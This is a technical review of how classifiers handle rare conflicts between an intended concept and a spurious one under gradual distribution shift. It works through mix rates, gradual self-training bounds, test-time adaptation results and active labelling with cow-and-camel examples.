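The shares can be far higher than the natural mix rates, because a subset can show a reversed pattern even if most of its inputs are not conflicts. For example, if each extra point of source accuracy raises accuracy by half a point on agreeing inputs and lowers it by two points on conflicting ones, the pattern reverses once conflicts make up more than a fifth of the subset. A subset covering 77% of the test set would then show the reversed pattern if conflicts made up just over 15% of the test set and all fell in that subset.

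The shares can also be too low. If every model relies on the background to the same degree, they all fail on the same photographs of cows on sand. Accuracy on those photographs is then unrelated to source accuracy, so OODSelect's selection criterion does not favor them. Some of the inputs that nearly every model gets wrong could be the conflicts that matter most.

More fundamentally, a mix rate is defined for two concepts, and OODSelect doesn't identify which concepts are involved. The inputs it selects sometimes suggest a concept. On the wildlife cameras, for example, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats in infrared, while the excluded ones included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For tissue samples, a person often can't recognise any concept. The concepts also aren't necessarily completely correlated in these benchmarks' source data, so the models may have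 seen labelled examples in training where the concepts conflict.

There is unlikely to be a typical natural rate, because the shares range from 6% to 77% and differ between two hospitals for the same task and source data. A mix rate measured at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at another. The reversal was weaker when Salaudeen and colleagues selected a subset with one family of networks and checked it with another, which fits the earlier evidence that the relevant conflicts depend on the network.

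OODSelect needs the correct label for every test input as well as all those models, so a user with unlabelled deployment data can't run it. Salaudeen and colleagues tried a simpler method that needs no labels. They picked the test inputs least similar to the source data, as measured by CLIP, a pretrained image model. These inputs often had a positive correlation, sometimes stronger than that of random subsets, so counting unfamiliar inputs is a poor way to estimate the mix rate.

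## Rare conflicts under gradual distribution shift

The mix rate can also change over time. In a gradual shift, it starts near zero and slowly rises. For example, a camera might at first photograph only cows on grass and camels on sand, then a few animals on the other ground, and more of them each week. Conflicts are rarest at the start, when acting on them would prevent the most mistakes.

### A hundred days of photographs

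Suppose 1,000 photographs come in every day and the mix rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. There is one conflict on day 1, two on day 2 and 100 on day 100. A user could train a disambiguation method on the first ten days, on all hundred days pooled, or on the last ten days.

| | First 10 days | All 100 days | Last 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Conflicts | 55 | 5,050 | 955 |
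| Mix rate | 0.55% | 5.05% | 9.55% |
| Batches of 64 with no conflict | 70% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Random labels for a 95% chance of one conflict | 544 | 58 | 30 |
| Conflicts of the rarer kind, if as lopsided as CelebA-CC | about 1 | 101 | 19 |

The 55 early conflicts are more than enough to choose between two good heads, but training the heads is difficult. With batches of 64, ACE's default variant selects nothing at such a low bound, and at least 70% of the pooled variant's selections are wrong. Even noticing the shift requires a good detector. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary photographs would need about 320,000 photographs of each kind at this rate of conflicts, though a score that shifts by two standard deviations on conflicts could reveal a group of this size in 10,000 photographs.

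Pooling gives the most conflicts, which matters most if one kind is much rarer than the other. But the mix rate is then half the lowest anyone has tested. ACE might still work if its bound is low enough. At a bound of 0.03, the pooled variant selects two photographs per batch, and 16% of batches contain fewer than two conflicts. Pooling suits DivDis less, because independent heads would have to disagree on 44,950 photographs where the concepts agree.

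The conflict rate over the last ten days is close to the tested rate of 0.1. A somewhat longer window would probably be better, since the last twenty days contain almost twice as many conflicts (1,810) at a rate only half a percentage point lower (9.05%). If the rate rose faster, a long window would dilute the recent conflicts more.

Mistakes accumulate during the wait, because a classifier that uses the background gets every conflict wrong. The lowest bound at which ACE's default variant selects anything is 3.1%. The average conflict rate over the latest ten days first passes 3.1% on day 36, by which time the classifier has made 666 mistakes. The average over all photographs so far passes it only on day 62, after 1,953 mistakes.

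### Gradual self-training

Most research on gradual shifts uses a different method, gradual self-training, which Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to label the first set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new classifier on those pseudo-labels, with regularisation to limit how complex it can become.
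4. Use the new classifier to label the next set, and continue until the most recent data.

The idea is that a classifier still labels most inputs correctly after a small shift, so its pseudo-labels can be used to train the next classifier. After a large shift it may get most inputs wrong, which would make its pseudo-labels useless for training.

The main theorem makes four assumptions. At every step, some linear classifier must separate the classes well, with a margin. The share of each class must stay the same, and the inputs must not be too large on average. The inputs within each class must also move only a short distance between steps. Kumar and colleagues measure this movement with the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is roughly the furthest that any point has to move to turn one distribution into the next. This distance, ρ, must be smaller than the margin 1/*R*, where *R* is the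 limit on the size of the classifier's weights.

Under these assumptions, the loss after *T* steps is at most

β^(*T*+1) × (α₀ + sampling error), where β = 2/(1 − ρ*R*)

Here α₀ is the loss on the source data, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs per step. Since β is at least 2, the bound after ten steps is at least 2,048 times the starting loss. With a starting loss of 0.1%, that puts the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

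In practice the method did much better than that. The table shows accuracy in percent on two datasets. In one, handwritten digits rotate from upright to about 60 degrees. The other has American yearbook portraits, which a classifier sorts by gender. The labelled portraits end in 1935 and the test portraits start in 1969.

| Training | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
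| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Pooling discards the order of the data, which loses almost all of the gain on the digits. Regularisation and hard pseudo-labels also mattered. In another run on the digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% without regularisation, and to 44.1% when the pseudo-labels were probabilities. A classifier already fits its own pseudo-labels, so training on them changes it little without regularisation and hard labels.

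*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) later improved the theory by replacing the exponential bound with one in which each step adds to the error rather than multiplying it. Apart from sampling error, the final error is at most the starting error plus a term proportional to *T*Δ, where *T* is the number of steps and Δ is the average distance between consecutive distributions. An intermediate number of steps is best, because sampling error accumulates over many steps, while using few steps leaves large jumps between distributions. The paper's experiments on four datasets showed this pattern.

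*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) refines the self-training step, and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) generates intermediate data where real data are missing. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested a single intermediate set between upright digits and digits rotated 60 degrees. The set helped most at about 30 degrees, but its exact angle mattered less than having an intermediate set at all.

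### How the wrong concept survives

In all of these successes, every input changes a little at each step. When the mix rate rises, by contrast, most photographs stay the same at each step and a few change completely. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case. They replaced a growing share of upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, adding one twentieth at each step, instead of rotating all the digits slowly. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy on the final data, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final data alone, so the gain of about 55 points seen with slow rotation had disappeared.

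Their theory predicts this. In the hundred-day example, only one photograph in 1,000 changes each day, but that photograph moves all the way from grass to sand. The Wasserstein-infinity distance between consecutive days is therefore large, however slowly the mix rate rises.

The newer bound can use other distances, including the average distance that points move, which stays small here. Wang and colleagues point out that a few outliers can make the Wasserstein-infinity distance unbounded while barely changing the average. But a small average distance only limits average error. On day 100, 10% of photographs have moved and a background classifier is wrong on 10%, so such a bound can hold even though the classifier fails on every conflict.

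The mistake persists through the pseudo-labels. If the source classifier uses the background, it labels the first cow on sand "camel". A new classifier that also uses the background fits this and every other pseudo-label perfectly. If the new classifier uses the animal instead, its predictions differ from the pseudo-labels on every conflict. Conflicts make up 0.1% of the pseudo-labelled examples on day 1 and 10% on day 100, so training penalises the intended concept more as they become more common.

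Gradual self-training therefore addresses a different problem from disambiguation. It is meant to keep one classifier accurate as its inputs drift, and it assumes that the classifier started with the right concept, or at least one that gives the right labels on nearby data. It never produces a second candidate concept for a person to choose.

The method could help if the pasture itself dried out over a summer. Photographs of cows would change only slightly from one day to the next, so yesterday's classifier would still label most of today's photographs correctly. Once the pasture looked like sand, the background would no longer separate the classes, and a classifier trained on the previous classifier's labels would have to use the animal's appearance.

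Generating intermediate data may not fix the problem either. Methods based on optimal transport match source inputs to later inputs that are close to them. If the background dominates that distance, a later image of a cow on sand will be closest to a source image of a camel on sand, and the data generated between them would pass the label "camel" to the cow.

### When self-training drops a misleading feature

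Self-training can also correct a classifier that relies partly on the wrong concept. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simple case in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. Their classifier computes a score by adding a contribution from the true feature to one from the misleading feature. The sign of the score gives the label and its size gives the confidence. Training on unlabelled deployment data minimises the average of exp(−|score|), which rewards confident predictions.

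Suppose the animal contributes 2 towards the correct label and the background contributes 1 towards whichever label it suggests. If animal and background are independent, the correct label gets a score of 3 in half the photographs and 1 in the other half, for an average loss of 0.21. Without the background, the score is always 2 and the loss is 0.14. Training therefore reduces the classifier's reliance on the background, which only adds noise to predictions that are already confident.

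If the classifier ignores the animal, the background's contribution instead lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, because a confident wrong answer counts the same as a confident right one. Training therefore increases the reliance on the background.

The theorem excludes this case with conditions on the starting classifier. With the total length of the weights fixed at 1, the true feature's weights must have a length of at least 1/2. The variance of the misleading feature's contribution must be below a small constant (0.03 can be enough). The classes must also be well separated, without a small isolated group of uncertain inputs, because such a group can increase reliance on the misleading feature even when most inputs are easy. Under these conditions, training almost completely removes the classifier's reliance on the misleading feature.

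Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting classifier in neural networks. On CelebA photographs, with gender as the intended concept and hair colour as the competing one, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. Gender and hair colour were perfectly correlated in the source data, but the starting classifier evidently used more than hair colour. On coloured digits, self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when the colour matched the digit in 95% of the source images. When the colour matched in 97% of them, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

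The theorem also requires the misleading feature to be independent of the label in deployment, which means a mix rate of 0.5 for balanced concepts. When conflicts are rare, the mix rate is well below that. In the cow and camel calculation, a mix rate of 0.1 gives 90% of photographs a score of size 3 and 10% a score of size 1. The average loss is then 0.08 with the background and 0.14 without it, so training favours keeping the background. Dropping it altogether lowers the loss only if the mix rate is above about 0.27.

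A smaller contribution from the background doesn't solve this. If the animal's contribution stays at 2, the loss at a mix rate of 0.1 is lowest when the background contributes about 1.1. The background contribution that minimizes the loss reaches zero only at a mix rate of 0.5. By this calculation, self-training would not remove the classifier's reliance on the background on any of the hundred days, even if the classifier mostly used the animal.

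More conflicts don't always help a self-training method. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, had a weaker model label data for a stronger one and varied the share of conflicting inputs in that data. More conflicts increased the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one when the weaker one had learned from balanced labels, but if it had learned the misleading correlation, the advantage shrank as the share of conflicts rose towards one half.

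The proposed remedy was to retrain the stronger model on the inputs it was most confident about. This improved accuracy in most comparisons. But when the weaker model was biased and the unlabelled data was balanced, the improvement came partly from filtering out conflicts, which are the inputs worth keeping for disambiguation.

### Adapting to a stream

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier as unlabelled inputs arrive, usually in small batches and without access to the source data. A common method, Tent, makes the classifier's predictions more confident. Others, such as SAR and EATA, do this only on inputs where the classifier is already fairly confident.

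A classifier's confidence is a poor indicator of its accuracy when it uses the wrong concept. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examined the group of Waterbirds images with the lowest accuracy and found that the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. Heat maps showed that the classifier relied more on the background in the confident mistakes. The paper's method, DeYO, cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the bird's shape but preserves much of the background's colour and texture. DeYO then trains on the images whose predictions change a lot after shuffling, since those predictions probably depended on the bird.

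*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with a new one, DualTTA, which also makes the classifier less confident where it seems to rely on superficial features. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 55.0 | 9.0 |
| SAR | 53.6 | 11.8 |
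| EATA | 52.2 | 17.6 |
| DeYO | 72.0 | 65.6 |
| DualTTA | 72.5 | 68.8 |

The three methods that rely on confidence did worse than leaving the classifier unchanged. DeYO and DualTTA did better, but their design assumes that the intended concept depends on shape. This is domain knowledge, like cropping the word out of a HappyFaces image, and it would favour the wrong head if the user wanted to classify the background. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare conflicts, because half of the Waterbirds test images are conflicting and Nguyen and colleagues did not vary that share.

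Over a long stream, mistakes can also accumulate. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that training for confidence amplifies any existing tendency to predict some classes too often, until all predictions collapse to a trivial solution. Their correction prevents this by giving each predicted class equal weight, but a classifier that relies on the background can predict cows and camels equally often and still get every conflict wrong.

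*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) treats misleading correlations and batches with a few inputs from a very different distribution as separate problems. If the mix rate rises over time, the same conflicts could look like a few outliers in the first week and like a misleading correlation by day 100.

### Whether the early conflicts are usable

The best argument that rare conflicts carry usable signal is that a user can store them. The 55 conflicts from the first ten days are still available on day 100, when a better head may recognise them. *TAPS* (2025) decides immediately whether to request a label for an input, and contrasts this with methods that keep unlabelled inputs in a buffer and choose later. A buffer seems better suited to a slow shift, because on day 1 it is hard to tell which photograph will matter.

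The timing of labels matters for the same reason. A person labelling 100 random photographs would find 0.1 conflicts on average if they labelled them all on day 1, about 5 if they labelled one a day for 100 days, and 10 if they labelled them all on day 100. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies how to spread a limited number of labels over a stream, and notes that earlier methods spread them uniformly even though some batches contribute much more than others. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests how well a classifier can adapt to long streams with very few labels. Both papers use labels to keep one classifier accurate, not to choose between concepts.

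Once a person has found one conflict, they can search for more like it. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) considered only the nearest neighbours of already labelled images as candidates for the next label. On collections of up to 10 billion images, this found rare concepts about as well as searching everything, with as little as a thousandth of the computation for selection. Storing and searching 100,000 photographs is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle.

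The search, like estimating the mix rate, needs features that represent the animal. A general pretrained image model might provide them, even if the user's network has learned only the background.

A gradual shift also shows which kinds of disagreement are growing, which a single set of photographs can't. Suppose the heads disagree on every conflict and on 20 blurry photographs a day. Conflicts then make up 22% of the disagreements in the first ten days and 83% in the last ten. Only the conflicts become more frequent, so a user could look first at whichever kind of disagreement is growing. This would be less useful if something else, such as the number of photographs taken at night, grew at the same time.

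The case against relying on early conflicts is that they are hard to distinguish from noise. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes conflicting training examples as atypical for a network, because they share a misleading feature with a much larger group but have a different label. Networks do noticeably better on conflicts they trained on than on new ones, which suggests they partly memorise the training conflicts. Unlabelled conflicts are even harder to spot, since a classifier that relies on the background can confidently label a cow on sand "camel".

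Early heads may therefore agree on the conflicts. If both use the background, all 55 conflicts may rank below the blurry photographs, and ACE would select the blurry ones. Carrying those heads forward could make this worse, because they would start each new day already disagreeing on the blurry photographs. It would probably be safer to keep the photographs but discard the heads, then train again from the source data once conflicts are more common.

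No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to run DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a slowly rising mix rate. Daniels and colleagues raise ACE's assumed lower bound during training, but their deployment data have a fixed mix rate in every run. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a growing share of rotated digits comes closest, but it follows a single classifier and has no competing concept. This experiment would be easy to run on MNIST-CIFAR by changing the pairing of digits and photographs slightly at each step, then training new heads on early, pooled and recent images.
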